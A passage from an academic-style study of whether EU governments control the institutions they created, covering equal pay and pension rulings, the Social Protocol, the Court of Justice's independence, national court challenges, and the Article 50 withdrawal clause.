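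Both accounts can be right, because a minister may know what a law will cost to implement without knowing how far judges will extend it. The dates of the directives help to separate the two kinds of knowledge. Governments agreed on the first two before April 1976, when the Court ruled in Defrenne's second case that employees could enforce Article 119 in national courts, even against private employers. They agreed on the third more than two years after that ruling, and they included an exception that let them keep different state pension ages for men and women. By then they evidently knew that the Court would hold them to the text they agreed.

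The file in Defrenne's case also records what some governments wanted before they knew the outcome. *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project* (Tas 2020) examines its 1,188 pages. Britain and Ireland argued that nobody should be able to rely on Article 119 in court without national legislation. They added that if the judges disagreed, they should at least rule out claims for past years, because the cost would be too great. The Commission argued that employees could enforce the article against the state but not against a private firm. The Court went further than the Commission had asked, but it accepted the warning about cost and barred claims for earlier periods, except from people who had already started proceedings.

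So two governments opposed the ruling openly and lost. But both had joined in 1973, and none of the six governments that had negotiated the article took part in the case. Their silence could mean that they approved or that they were not paying attention.

Governments then became more careful. Britain vetoed most new equality legislation in the 1980s, and the two directives that did pass contained hardly any new rights. Margaret Thatcher complained to the Commission's president, Jacques Delors, that the equal pay directive was holding her country back, but she could not use her veto to remove it. Irish opinion, by contrast, became more favourable. Less than a decade after the Irish government had opposed Defrenne, a parliamentary committee credited the Community with changes in employment that "might otherwise have taken decades to achieve". These included maternity leave and the end of rules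 that made women give up their jobs when they married. Someone looking only at Ireland's position in 1984 could have wrongly concluded that the country had always wanted these changes.

The equal pay article still creates obligations that governments struggle to meet. In January 2026 the Dutch government expected to miss the deadline for implementing the newest equal pay directive. Universiteit Leiden (2026) reported that the European Commission considers the deadline binding, and that a law professor thought employees might be able to sue the state.

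### Barber and the pensions protocol

Pensions were the most expensive part of equal pay. In 1971 the Court held that state pensions were not pay, which spared governments the largest cost. In 1986 it ruled that company pensions could count as pay. Within about two months, the governments responded with a directive that gave company schemes until 1993 to treat men and women equally and let them keep different pension ages for even longer.

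Then, in May 1990, the Court ruled in favour of Douglas Barber, whose employer had made him redundant at 52. The company's scheme would have given a woman of that age an immediate pension, but men qualified only at 55. The Court held that this breached Article 119. Since a treaty article outranks a directive, the governments' exception for pension ages no longer protected the schemes.

The judges again tried to limit claims about the past, but their wording was so vague that lawyers could read it in several ways. For a man who worked from 1970 to 2000 and then retired, a ruling that covered every pension paid after May 1990 would require his scheme to apply equal terms to all thirty years of his service. If the ruling covered only pension rights earned after that date, equal terms would apply to only about the last ten. Pierson cites estimates that full retroactivity would have cost private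 schemes up to £40 billion in Britain and DM 35 billion in Germany. The pension industry lobbied Brussels perhaps harder than any industry had before.

At Maastricht, all twelve governments signed a protocol that imposed the cheaper reading on everyone except people who had already brought claims. In 1993, before the treaty took effect, the Court adopted the same reading in another case. A year later it held that the protocol did not cover the right to join a scheme. Women whose employers had excluded them could therefore claim membership back to April 1976, although they had to pay the missing contributions and national time limits still applied.

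An intergovernmentalist can point out that governments recognised a threat, used the most demanding procedure they had and got what they wanted. The judges yielded immediately, and the episode may have made them more cautious.

Pierson emphasised how hard it was for governments to secure the protocol. They had already tried an ordinary directive, which failed. They needed unanimity, and got it because they all feared the costs and none stood to gain much from paying them. They were already negotiating a new treaty, so they did not have to call a separate conference. Even then, they only reduced what was owed for the past. They left in place the rule that company pensions are pay, and schemes had to treat men and women equally from then on. The protocol is good evidence that governments can contain an unwelcome consequence, but it is not much evidence of whether they could have taken back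 the power that produced it.

It also complicates Pierson's argument that sunk costs protect European rules. Pension funds had spent decades setting contributions on the assumption that women would retire earlier, and these sunk costs gave governments a reason to resist the Court. Sunk costs protect the rule people adapted to first, which is usually the national one when European law is new.

### Safety at work and social security

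The Single European Act of 1986 let the Council adopt rules on workplace health and safety by qualified majority. Progress had been slow until then. The Commission first warned about asbestos in 1962, but the Community did not legislate on it until 1983, and then only in part. Under the new voting rule, governments adopted a general directive on workplace safety in 1989 and twelve more specific ones by 1993.

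Pierson found the content of the workplace safety rules more surprising than their number. He relied on the German researcher Volker Eichener, who found that the standards were often higher than those of any member state. A common market may need common safety rules for machines sold across borders, but it has no obvious need for common rules about how factories operate. The southern members had the most to lose because their standards were the lowest. Eichener argued that specialists wrote the rules in committees, picking the best practice from each country, while the Commission coordinated them and promoted the more ambitious ideas. Southern governments had too few specialists to keep up, and some of those they sent came to support the higher standards.

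But governments had announced part of this result themselves. As Warlouzet points out, the Single European Act committed them to harmonise upwards on occupational health and safety, so its readers had no reason to expect low standards. The southern members may also have accepted higher standards as part of a wider bargain, since the share of the Community budget that went to poorer regions roughly tripled between 1985 and 1995. Pierson distrusted explanations of this kind. When Peter Lange used one to explain why poorer states signed the Social Protocol, Pierson replied that it might be correct but that Lange had offered no evidence. The bargain explanation might be correct here too, but it also lacks evidence. Minutes of what Spanish or Greek ministers said about the directives would be more useful than either side's reasoning.

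A dispute over working hours is clearer evidence that a government was surprised. Thatcher's government had accepted majority voting on safety at work. The Commission proposed a limit of 48 hours a week as a health and safety measure, so Britain could not veto it. Her successor's government abstained when the Council adopted the directive in 1993, then asked the Court to annul it. In 1996 the Court struck out a sentence about Sunday rest but upheld everything else, confirming that "safety" included the length of the working week. This is conversion in Thelen's sense, though the other governments supported it.

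The Court's influence over social security grew more quietly. The Treaty of Rome required the Council to adopt, by unanimous vote, the measures workers needed to keep their benefits when they moved between member states. This was uncontroversial because governments already had treaties with one another on the subject, and Italy, which had many workers abroad, strongly wanted the rules. Then individual migrants began to bring cases. By Pierson's figures, the Court received about one new social policy case in 1968 and about 45 in 1992. By the early 1990s it had issued more than 300 rulings on social security coordination alone.

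As a result, governments could no longer reserve most benefits for their own citizens or require people to spend them within the country. In the 1980s West Germany considered a minimum pension and dropped the idea, partly because foreigners who had worked there for a while could have taken the pension home with them. No treaty prohibited the scheme, but earlier rulings had made it less attractive. A government that wanted such a pension would see this as a loss of control, although it would not show up in Council votes.

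According to Pierson, governments noticed the results only at the end of the 1980s. They then agreed unanimously that a state could keep certain benefits from being paid abroad if it notified the others and they all approved, which they generally did. Italy's interest in the system suggests that they went no further because any large reduction in migrants' rights needed the consent of the countries the migrants came from. The political scientist Lisa Conant argues in *Court of Justice of the European Union and Crisis in the EU* that the Court's activism on free movement and equal treatment contributed to Britain's departure. If so, the lack of smaller corrections may have made that departure more likely.

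### Britain and the Social Protocol

At Maastricht in 1991, most governments wanted more majority voting on social policy and expected Britain to agree to a weak version. John Major, the British prime minister, refused every version. To save the conference, the others accepted a suggestion from Delors and signed a protocol without Britain. They used an earlier, more ambitious draft, which allowed majority votes on working conditions, equality at work and help for people excluded from the labour market.

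Pierson thought that some of the eleven governments had supported this draft only because they were sure Britain would block it, and then suddenly had to keep their word. Warlouzet's history gives some reason to doubt this. The same eleven had adopted a charter of workers' rights without Britain in 1989, and the Commission had followed it with 47 proposals. But the charter was not binding, so signing it had also committed them to little.

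Major's choice is better evidence of a short horizon. If he had signed the weak text, Britain would have kept its veto, and no later British government could have given it up without a new treaty. By staying out, he pleased the right wing of his party but let the winner of each later election decide whether to join. Suppose Labour, which wanted to join, had a 40 percent chance of winning each time. The exclusion would then have about a one in five chance (0.6³) of surviving three elections. Pierson predicted that a single Labour victory would produce a change that no later government could reverse without a constitutional crisis in Europe.

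Labour won in May 1997 and announced within days that Britain would join. The Amsterdam Treaty moved the protocol's provisions into the main treaty, and by the end of the year governments had extended the directives on works councils and parental leave to Britain. The Conservatives promised in their 2010 manifesto to negotiate the return of powers over social and employment law, but they spent the next five years in coalition with the Liberal Democrats, who disagreed. When David Cameron renegotiated Britain's membership in 2015 and 2016, he left employment law out of his demands. Pierson's prediction therefore held for as long as Britain was a member, but this was a mild test because no British government formally asked for the powers back.

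Britain recovered control over its social policy by leaving the Union in 2020. Other governments' vetoes therefore cannot explain why it has since kept most European employment law. Its trade agreement with the Union discourages it from lowering labour standards in ways that affect trade, but does not require it to follow European equal pay doctrine. Yet in 2023 a Conservative government wrote part of the European case law on equal pay into British legislation so that it would survive the repeal of other European rules. Employers and employees had adapted to that law, as Pierson would expect. An intergovernmentalist could answer that Conservatives had come to like it, or had never disliked it as much as they claimed.

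The protocol's own results were modest. Governments used it to pass the long-stalled directive on works councils, and employers and unions negotiated directives on parental leave and part-time work. Debusscher describes those two as minimum agreements that required no significant policy changes. Governments had delegated more power than some of them intended, but they did not lose control of it.

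### Did the exclusion of pay hold?

In their agreement, the eleven governments allowed majority votes on working conditions but protected themselves by excluding pay, the right of association and the right to strike. Both the power and the exclusion later passed into the main treaty, and in 2022 they came into conflict.

In October of that year the Union adopted the Minimum Wage Directive under its power over working conditions. According to EZA's *Minimum wage directive case*, states where collective agreements cover fewer than 80 percent of workers must promote bargaining and draw up an action plan, and states with a legal minimum wage must follow common procedures for setting and updating it. Denmark has no legal minimum wage because unions and employers settle pay there, and it saw the directive as the beginning of European control over wages. Denmark and Sweden voted against the directive,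 and Denmark then asked the Court to annul all of it. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice confirms validity of essential elements of ‘minimum wages’* reports that Sweden supported the action.

An advocate general, who advises the Court, recommended in January 2025 that it do as Denmark asked. In November the judges annulled only two provisions (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court confirms the validity of a large part of the Directive*, 2025). One listed criteria, such as purchasing power and productivity, that governments had to consider when setting a minimum wage. The other prevented governments that index the wage automatically from letting it fall. The rest of the directive stands, including the rules on collective bargaining.

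The judges read the exclusion as a ban on "direct interference" in the determination of pay, as quoted in *CJEU Case C-19/23 / Judgment* (2025), a summary by FRA, the Union's fundamental rights agency. *EU May Not Regulate Member States’ Minimum Wages at Substantive Level* (2026), written by lawyers for the National Law Review, concludes that the Union may regulate procedure and transparency but not the level of wages. The exclusion therefore kept the Union from setting the amount of pay, but not from regulating much of what surrounds it. Governments must still choose reference values, for example 60 percent of the median wage, to judge whether their minimum is adequate. This requirement does not set a wage, but a government in 1991 might reasonably have thought that the exclusion of "pay" covered it.

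Most governments had voted for the directive and the Court cut it back, so the case does not fit the picture of an agent escaping from its principals. Denmark lost control mainly to other governments, whose views on minimum wages had changed. Pollack's account fits best, because the Court was applying a limit that governments had written thirty years earlier. But the Court decided what the limit meant, and Denmark would need the consent of every government that outvoted it to put a stricter reading in the treaty.

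### How far the cases can settle the argument

Pierson chose fields where European law had grown, and he acknowledged that critics could call such cases unrepresentative. Warlouzet's history also covers areas where European policy failed to grow. Governments rejected the large programme of training and investment that Delors proposed in 1993, repeated proposals for European economic planning achieved little, and health care, pensions and education remained national. All of Pierson's cases concern regulation, where the Community makes a rule and employers or national treasuries pay for it. Governments kept much more control over policies that needed large sums from a common budget. An institution that works through rules may therefore be harder to control than one that has to ask its members for money each year.

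Intentions are hard to document even in the cases he chose. He cited Moravcsik and the historian Alan Milward, who had worked in the archives, for the view that governments expected nothing of Article 119. His opponents therefore accept that its effects surprised governments. Milward's broader argument was that governments built the Community to strengthen their own states, and one misjudged article does not refute it. The interviews about the 1970s directives are weaker evidence than the archives. Helen Wallace had warned that participants seldom admit to having been confused, which makes the officials' admissions to Hoskyns more striking. But many governments regretted the directives by the time she interviewed the officials, who might have preferred to seem surprised rather than admit they had agreed knowingly.

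Britain and Ireland made their written objections in Defrenne's case before the ruling, so the objections do not have this problem. Together with the dispute over working hours, they count against any claim that European social law simply gave governments what they wanted. The cost estimates for the 1970s directives and the commitment to higher safety standards count against Pierson, who made governments look more short-sighted than they were. Both sides can explain the pensions protocol and Britain's retention of equal pay law. Pierson's case is stronger on how policies persisted than on whether governments failed to foresee the results, since even governments that knew what they were agreeing to could rarely undo it when they or their successors changed their minds.

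## Can governments overrule their agent? Evidence from the Court of Justice

Moravcsik conceded that most governments had neither expected nor wanted the Court of Justice to become so powerful. That does not explain how the judges gained this power, or why governments that could rewrite the treaties did not stop them. In *Who Are the "Masters of the Treaty"?* (1998), the political scientist Karen Alter traces the Court's power to a procedure that hardly anyone had thought important in 1957.

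### What governments thought they were creating

According to Alter, the six founding governments wanted a court mainly to protect them from the Commission. The Court began in the Coal and Steel Community, where its task was to keep the High Authority, the Commission's forerunner, within its powers. Most of the Treaty of Rome's articles on the Court's mandate still concern this task. Governments also expected the judges to settle disputes over vague legislation and to hear complaints that a state had broken the rules, but only the Commission or another government could bring such a complaint. They also weakened enforcement. A state that broke the Coal and Steel Community's rules could be fined or lose payments, but under the Treaty of Rome the Court could only declare it in breach.

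The preliminary ruling was the procedure that mattered. A national judge who is unsure what a Community rule means can pause the case, ask the Court, and then use the answer to decide the case. For example, if a farmer thinks officials have misapplied a Community subsidy, the judge can ask what the subsidy regulation requires. Governments did not intend private parties to use the procedure against national laws, and the treaty gave the Court no authority to rule on whether a national law was compatible with Community law in a preliminary ruling.

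Alter's evidence for these intentions includes interviews with two of the treaty's negotiators and a former commissioner. She conducted them in the 1990s, when the Court was already controversial and people had reason to say they had never meant to create it in that form. But papers that the French, German and Italian parliaments considered in 1957, before the rulings that made the Court controversial, support what the interviewees told her.

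### Doctrine first, costs later

In 1963 the Court decided the case of Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch firm that had imported a chemical from West Germany and objected to paying a higher customs duty than before. The treaty forbade governments to raise such duties. Lawyers for several governments argued that this was a matter between states, but the Court established the doctrine of direct effect by holding that the firm could rely on the treaty in a Dutch court. A year later, in *Costa v ENEL*, the Court considered the case of Flaminio Costa, an Italian lawyer who had refused to pay a small electricity bill in protest at the nationalisation of the power companies. It set out the doctrine of supremacy, under which Community law prevails over conflicting national law, including laws passed later.

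Together the two doctrines turned preliminary rulings into a way of enforcing the treaty. Anyone in a dispute with a government could now argue that a national law broke Community law, and the national judge could send the question to Luxembourg. The Court still said that it could only interpret Community law, but it would describe the kind of national law that would be incompatible, which usually left the national judge in little doubt. Federico Mancini, one of the Court's judges, wrote that the national judge was "led hand in hand as far as the door".

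Neither ruling burdened governments much at the time. The Italian nationalisation survived, so Italy had nothing to disobey. The legal scholar Trevor Hartley described this as a common tactic, in which the Court announces a principle, surrounds it with qualifications or finds a reason not to apply it, and removes the qualifications in later cases if nobody protests too loudly. The Commission helped through its choice of lawsuits. A former director of its legal service told Alter that it sought cases that would build doctrine and avoided those that would stir up political passions.

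Alter explains the governments' inaction by their short time horizons, and her evidence is better than most of what Pierson offered. Government lawyers had warned against exactly these interpretations, so ministers knew of the danger. But they may have thought it unlikely as well as distant. In the 1960s there was little Community law to enforce, and both the Italian Constitutional Court and France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, refused to put it above national law. Governments also thought they could prevent objectionable laws by controlling legislation. Alter herself says waiting "was not stupid", so it is difficult to tell whether leaders discounted the future or took a reasonable risk that turned out badly.

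Charles de Gaulle asked in 1968 for a revision of the Court's powers, according to Michel Debré, his former prime minister. The other governments did not want to reopen the treaty, least of all for France, so the request came to nothing. This account rests on Debré's later recollection and does not specify which powers de Gaulle wanted to cut. If it is accurate, a powerful government saw the problem only four years after *Costa* and was already too late to correct it alone.

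### The German tax dispute

A dispute that began in 1966 shows why governments could no longer simply ignore the Court. West Germany then taxed goods each time they changed hands, so a German product had been taxed several times before it reached a shop. To tax imports equally, customs officers charged a "turnover equalisation tax" on them, based on an estimate of the tax already paid on a comparable German product. Importers suspected the estimates were too high. Article 95 of the treaty forbade states to tax imports more heavily than similar domestic goods. In a case involving the importer Lütticke, the Court held that this article had direct effect.

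Hundreds of thousands of refund claims followed. The finance ministry announced that it considered the ruling invalid and told customs officers and tax courts to ignore it. The ministry employed the customs officers but not the judges, and lower tax courts insisted on examining, case by case, whether the tax was discriminatory. Lawyers published articles accusing the government of intimidating plaintiffs, and members of the Bundestag asked how a state under the rule of law could order its courts to disregard a valid judgment.

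The government then turned to legal argument. Lawyers at the economics ministry arranged a test case in which they argued that the relevant article was Article 97, rather than the one everyone had been relying on. They said Article 97 allowed countries with this type of tax to set average rates and did not have direct effect. The Court agreed, so the importers lost their standing to sue and the government no longer had to fear the mass of refunds.

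The government had won on the financial question, but Article 95 still had direct effect. Traders in every member state could use it to challenge discriminatory taxes, although the Council had adopted no new legislation, and the precedent later caused problems for Germany too. A finance minister facing thousands of claims had good reason to accept this outcome. Because the Court gave way on the expensive point and kept the principle, an intergovernmentalist can cite the case as readily as Alter can. But the failure of the ministry's order favours Alter's account. Without the German tax courts, the government could easily have disregarded the ruling and would never have needed the Court's agreement.

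National judges had their own reasons to cooperate with the Court. Pavone and Kelemen (2019), in *The Evolving Judicial Politics of European Integration*, describe how lower courts gained power by working directly with it, since Community law let them challenge statutes they otherwise had to apply. Supreme courts had less to gain, and France's Conseil d'État accepted the supremacy of Community law only in 1989. Judges in some countries still refer few questions to the Court. Conant reports that British judges made only 27 percent as many references as German ones. The Court's hold over governments therefore varied by country and depended on national judges, whom it could not appoint or instruct.

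### Why the governments did not act together

Once national courts enforced the Court's rulings, governments could escape them only by changing European law, and overturning the Court's reading of the treaties required unanimity. According to Alter, the Benelux countries and Germany would have refused to agree. The Benelux countries valued a court in which a small state's judge has the same vote as a large state's. Germany had long wanted a more federal Europe and saw the Court as a step towards it. Britain and France, by contrast, usually resisted giving the Court new powers.

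Governments could try to appoint more cautious judges. Alter interviewed judges from eight countries, along with officials and legal scholars, and found that only France and Germany seemed to have tried this. Elsewhere, governments gave more weight to party ties, legal background or a good command of French. A cautious judge would in any case have only one vote among many.

Britain made the most serious attempt to weaken the Court, before and during the negotiations that led to the Amsterdam Treaty. British Eurosceptics wanted a political body that could veto or delay judgments. Since no other government would reopen the Court's mandate, Britain asked for less: an appeal against unwelcome rulings, limits on damages for governments that had acted in good faith, and a clause confirming that judges could limit the retroactive effect of their rulings. The appeal would have gone to the Court itself,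 and the judges could already do much of the rest. The other governments still refused all of it. In March 1996, the month the negotiations opened, the Court ruled that Britain could owe damages to Spanish fishermen, and Germany to a French brewery.

### A game between the Court and governments

The best statement of the opposing view, Garrett, Kelemen and Schulz's *The European Court of Justice, National Governments, and Legal Integration* (1998), appeared in the same issue of *International Organization* as Alter's article. They agree with Alter that the judges act strategically, but think the judges give way when governments can hurt them. They model a dispute as a game in which the Court decides whether to rule against a government. If it does, the government decides whether to comply, and if it refuses, the other governments decide whether to help it reverse the ruling. The table ranks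 the four possible results from best (1) to worst (4).

| Result | For the Court | For the government |
|---|---|---|
| The Court rules for the government | 3 | 1 |
| The Court rules against it and it complies | 1 | 3 |
| It defies the ruling alone | 2 | 4 |
| Other governments help it reverse the ruling | 4 | 2 |

The outcome of the game depends on whether the other governments would help the government in the case reverse a ruling against it. If they would, it prefers reversal to compliance, so it would resist the ruling. The Court foresees this and rules in the government's favour, because reversal is the worst result for the judges. If the others would stay out, the government would rather comply than resist alone, so the Court can safely rule against it. In both cases, the governments never override a ruling as long as everyone knows what the others will do.

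Real governments and judges know less than this and meet repeatedly. Under those conditions, Garrett and colleagues predict that the Court will give way to governments less when its precedents are clear, because abandoning them would make it look political. They expect governments to resist more when a ruling is expensive at home, and to act together when the Court is very activist and its rulings hurt many of them. They tested these predictions on three series of disputes, about bans on farm imports, equal treatment in company pensions, and the liability of states that break Community law, and reported broad support for all three. The Barber protocol fits the predictions well, since the ruling threatened nearly every government with large costs.

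They chose only controversial cases, reasonably arguing that an uncontroversial case reveals little about what governments thought. Such a sample can show that governments sometimes restrain the Court, but not how often. Their model, like Tsebelis and Garrett's, implied that judges would become more cautious after the Single European Act. Yet in *Francovich* (1991), the Court held that people could claim damages from a state that had failed to carry out a directive, a remedy that is not in the treaty. Majority voting had not made the treaty easier to amend, so the prediction may still hold for rulings on ordinary legislation.

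Alter and her opponents disagree less than the names of their schools suggest. If the other governments are usually too divided to support one that objects to a ruling, the model of Garrett and colleagues implies the court Alter describes, which rules as it likes while governments comply. Garrett had argued in earlier work that if governments neither changed nor evaded the legal system, it must serve their interests, and Alter called this circular. The model shows the same flaw, because a government that complies for lack of allies does so against its own preferences.

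### Counting rulings

Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008), in *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, looked for government influence in a large body of rulings from 1987 to 1997. They measured each government's preferences using its written observations to the Court, and gave more weight to governments with more votes in the Council, since those would count for more in an attempt at override. They then examined whether the Court tended to rule for the side with more support, controlling for the advocate general's recommendation, a rough guide to the legal merits. They found that governments' preferences had a "systematic and substantively important impact" on rulings, and attributed this to the threats of override and noncompliance.

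Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell re-examined the same data in 2012 and came to the opposite conclusion. They found that in over 90 percent of the relevant cases, governments could have overridden the Court only if they all agreed. They also argued that noncompliance leads to more lawsuits, which give the judges more opportunities to rule, and that the few times governments tried to nullify the Court's decisions, it carried on much as before. Stone Sweet had already written in *The European Court of Justice and the judicialization of EU governance* (2010) that the Court typically has the "last word" on constitutional questions.

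Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla replied in the same issue that their critics had misunderstood the argument. It requires only that judges believe the risk of override rises as more governments object, even if override remains unlikely. They also tested the neofunctionalist predictions that Stone Sweet and Brunell had defended and found no support for them.

The 90 percent figure seriously weakens override as an explanation, because judges should not worry much about a risk that one government can remove. The correlation remains, however. Judges may fear that a government will be slow to comply, or they may find an argument more persuasive when six governments make it. The advocate general's opinion only partly rules out the second possibility, since advocates general read the same observations.

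Larsson and Naurin (2016), in *Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty*, used newer data, on preliminary rulings from 1997 to 2008. For each legal question they recorded whether governments argued for "more Europe" or for national control, and which way the Court went. They too found a strong correlation, which the legal merits could not fully explain. Their version of the theory stresses that judges cannot be sure which rulings governments will reverse. Judges watch for signals and sometimes misread them, so the threat of override is real but, in Larsson and Naurin's word, "blunt".

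Conant reports two of their results that are more informative than the overall correlation. Observations in favour of more Europe had four times as much influence as those in favour of national control. This suggests that the Court listens mainly to governments that agree with it, but it also fits the theory of override, because a government that supports the Court would vote against reversal. The Court also paid more attention to governments in fields where a qualified majority could pass corrective legislation than in fields that required unanimity. Persuasion alone does not predict this difference, since the Council's voting rule does not affect the quality of a government's argument.

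The second result means that the Court heeds governments least in taxation and social security, the fields where they kept their vetoes because they cared most about policy there.

### What a small number of overrides can mean

Martin's problem of how to interpret quiet governments also applies to overrides. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the judges would like to rule against governments in 60 of 100 cases.

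- A free court does so in all 60, and governments are too divided to reverse any of them.
- A careful court sees that governments would reverse 20 of the 60, gives way in those and rules against governments in 40.
- A careful court with poor information gives way in only 15 of the 20, rules against governments in 45 and suffers five overrides.

The free court and the well-informed, careful court were never overridden, while the court with five overrides is far from the most independent. The figure of 60 separates them, but nobody can observe it.

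A better test would compare cases in which the judges want the same thing but governments differ in their ability to respond. Larsson and Naurin's comparison of voting rules does this in part, but tax cases differ from product safety cases in more than the voting rule. Another approach is to look at timing. Conant cites a study by Castro-Montero and colleagues which found that the Court is most inclined to accommodate governments in years of treaty revision and shortly before governments sign. The timing of treaty conferences has little to do with the merits of the cases, so this is good evidence that the judges are cautious, although the damages rulings of March 1996 show that their caution has limits.

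The cleanest comparison would be between rulings in one policy area before and after its voting rules changed. When governments moved most asylum law to majority voting, a court that feared being overruled should have begun to defer to them more, while one that didn't would have ruled as before. Researchers would have to account for the Parliament, which gained a veto at the same time.

Governments override the Court more often than Stone Sweet and Brunell's figure suggests. In *Political and constitutional overrides*, Larsson (2020) examined the rulings most likely to be overridden, those from 1997 to 2008 that favoured more European integration even though governments with at least 30 percent of the Council's votes had argued against it. He found 27 such rulings and counted seven overrides.

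| Ruling | What the Court decided | Later legislation |
|---|---|---|
| *Kreil*, 2000 | Equal treatment law applies to jobs in the armed forces | States may exempt the armed forces from the ban on age discrimination (2000) |
| *Grzelczyk*, 2001 | A foreign student may claim a minimum income | States may refuse students aid until they gain permanent residence (2004) |
| *Ninni-Orasche*, 2003 | A very short job can give someone the rights of a worker | People who have worked only briefly keep those rights under stricter conditions (2004) |
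| *Bidar*, 2005 | A foreign student may claim help with living costs | The same rule on students (2004) |
| *Watts*, 2006 | Patients can recover the full cost of hospital care abroad | Repayment stops at what the care would cost at home (2011) |
| *Laval*, 2007 | Unions may not strike to win posted workers more than minimum pay | Posted workers are entitled to normal "remuneration" (2018) |
| *SECAP*, 2008 | A state may not automatically reject very low bids for public works | Public buyers may give more weight to social and environmental aims (2014) |

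The total of seven is generous. Governments adopted the rule on students eleven months before the *Bidar* judgment, so they cannot have been responding to it, though the case was already pending. The *Kreil* directive did not change women's access to the armed forces and only stopped similar reasoning from being applied to age limits. The correction of *Laval* took more than ten years and dealt with one of the three points at issue. Still, Larsson's list contradicts the idea that governments can do nothing about a ruling based on the treaty. Several of the rulings on it were based on the treaty, and governments limited their effects with ordinary legislation. He also cites a finding that 66 percent of the Court's cases involve no interpretation of the treaties at all. This does not necessarily contradict the 90 percent figure, because the two cover different sets of cases and some ordinary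 laws also need unanimity.

When legislation narrows a right that the Court has found in the treaty, the judges must decide whether to accept it. In 2008 they accepted a limit on student aid, allowing the Netherlands to require five years' residence, in line with the directive. In *Barber*, an earlier case on pensions, they had refused to accept such a limit. Governments that correct the Court by ordinary law therefore still depend on its cooperation.

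Larsson distinguishes political overrides, which change the effect of a ruling, from constitutional ones, which cut back a court's mandate. None of the seven overrides in his sample was constitutional. The closest he found was an older case, the Maastricht protocol that shielded Ireland's ban on abortion from European law after the *Grogan* ruling. As Pollack would expect, governments could reverse particular results when enough of them disliked the same one. But the Court kept the authority that had produced those results, which Pierson would expect.

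Alter thought that governments would not agree to the Court's doctrines if asked to decide anew, and in the 1990s they did refuse to write supremacy into the treaty. By 2007, however, they had had more than forty years to adapt to supremacy, and all of them attached a declaration to the Lisbon Treaty that recalled the Court's case law on it. The declaration is not binding, and governments had dropped a binding version that was in an earlier draft treaty.

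### When national courts refuse

If national judges gave the Court its power over governments, they could also withhold it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court threatened to do this in 1993, when it approved the Maastricht Treaty. It held that the Union has only the powers that member states have given it, and that German judges would decide for themselves whether a European act exceeded those powers. Any act that exceeded them would not be binding in Germany.

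For years the German judges did not carry out the threat. In 2014 they sent the Court their first preliminary question, about a promise by the European Central Bank to buy the bonds of countries in financial trouble. The Court upheld the programme in 2015, and the German judges accepted the answer. But on 5 May 2020 they rejected the Court's ruling that another programme, the PSPP, was lawful. Under the PSPP, the central bank had bought more than two trillion euros of public bonds. The German judges called the ruling incomprehensible and held that it exceeded the Court's powers. They gave the central bank three months to show that it had weighed the programme's economic side effects. Otherwise, Germany's Bundesbank would have to stop taking part.

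The judgment changed little in practice. The central bank supplied documents through the Bundesbank, the German government and parliament said they were satisfied, and the purchases continued. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany in June 2021 and closed them in December, after the government had formally affirmed the supremacy of European law and promised to do what it could to avoid a repetition. It could not promise more, because a German government cannot tell its constitutional court how to rule. Private citizens had brought the complaints, and ministers had defended the bond purchases against them. So the sharpest challenge to the Court from the EU's largest member state did not return any control to the German government.

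In Poland, the challenge came from the government. After the Law and Justice party won power in 2015, it filled three seats on the Constitutional Tribunal to which the previous parliament had already elected judges, then began remaking the ordinary courts. The Court's basis for responding was a February 2018 ruling on a complaint by Portuguese judges that pay cuts threatened their independence. Seierstad explains in *The Obligation to Establish and Uphold Judicial Independence under Article 19(1) TEU* that the Court used the case to establish that member states must protect the independence of any national court that may rule on Union law. It then found the pay cuts lawful, so Portugal had no reason to object, just as Italy had none in 1964.

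In October 2018 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend a law that forced Supreme Court judges to retire at 65, and by December the government had reinstated them. The government resisted for longer over a new chamber that disciplined judges. In July 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that the Court of Justice had no authority to issue such orders about Polish courts. In October, at the prime minister's request, the Tribunal found parts of the Union's founding treaty incompatible with the constitution. Later that month the Court of Justice fined Poland a million euros a day for keeping the chamber in operation. Poland did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from its European funds, and the General Court, the Union's lower court, upheld the deductions in February 2025.

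On 18 December 2025 the Court held that both of the Tribunal's 2021 decisions had broken Union law, and that a state cannot invoke its constitutional identity to escape the common rules on judicial independence. It also found that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court, because of serious irregularities in the appointment of three of its judges and its president. By then Poland had a different government, which had not defended the Tribunal's decisions.

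Marek Safjan, a former Polish judge at the Court, had noted this growth in its role a year earlier, in Review of Democracy's *The Independence of the European Courts at Risk?* (2024). He said national judges had been defended with instruments that are "in a sense" federalist, and he saw the Court becoming a true constitutional court for the Union. The treaty article the Court used says only that member states shall provide remedies sufficient to ensure effective legal protection. It is hard to believe that every government that signed the Lisbon Treaty thought it was giving the Court a say in how national judges retire. But most governments did not want to stop the Court from using that power against Poland, and several supported the Commission in the proceedings. Removing the power would have required every government to agree, including those that were glad to see the judges do what ministers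 had found too awkward to do themselves.

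## Can governments leave or close the institution? Withdrawal, expiry and obstruction

A government that cannot change an institution may still be able to leave it, and governments acting together can let it lapse or close it down. In 1994 Pierson called leaving the European Community "virtually unthinkable" for its members, because integration kept raising the cost of exit. He suggested that governments might be continuing with integration because leaving had become so expensive, rather than because cooperation served them well. Since Britain left the European Union, economists have been able to estimate the cost of leaving.

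### The right to leave

The Treaty of Rome had no end date and did not mention withdrawal. Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, left in 1985, but only after all ten member states had ratified a treaty change. The Lisbon Treaty later added Article 50, which lets a state leave without the others' consent. The state notifies the European Council and has two years to negotiate terms. Any agreement needs a qualified majority of the remaining governments and the Parliament's consent, but membership ends after two years even if the talks fail.

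John Kerr, the British diplomat who drafted the European Union's withdrawal clause, later said he had imagined a dictator using it after the Union had suspended his country's rights, but the British government was the first to use it.

Article 50 makes it easy for a state to leave the European Union but hard for it to negotiate the terms. Only a unanimous vote of the other governments can extend the two-year negotiating period, so a state that is not ready in time depends on all of them. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and needed three extensions before it left on 31 January 2020. The Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a departing state may cancel its notice without the other governments' consent. But once a state has left, it can return only if every member agrees.

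David Cameron had first tried to use the possibility of leaving to change Britain's terms of membership. In February 2016 the other governments offered him a temporary limit on benefits for newly arrived European workers, and a statement that "ever closer union" did not commit Britain to further integration. These were small concessions for such a large member, which fits Pierson's expectation that threats to leave would become less believable as leaving became more damaging. But in June, 52 percent of British voters chose to leave.

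### What leaving cost

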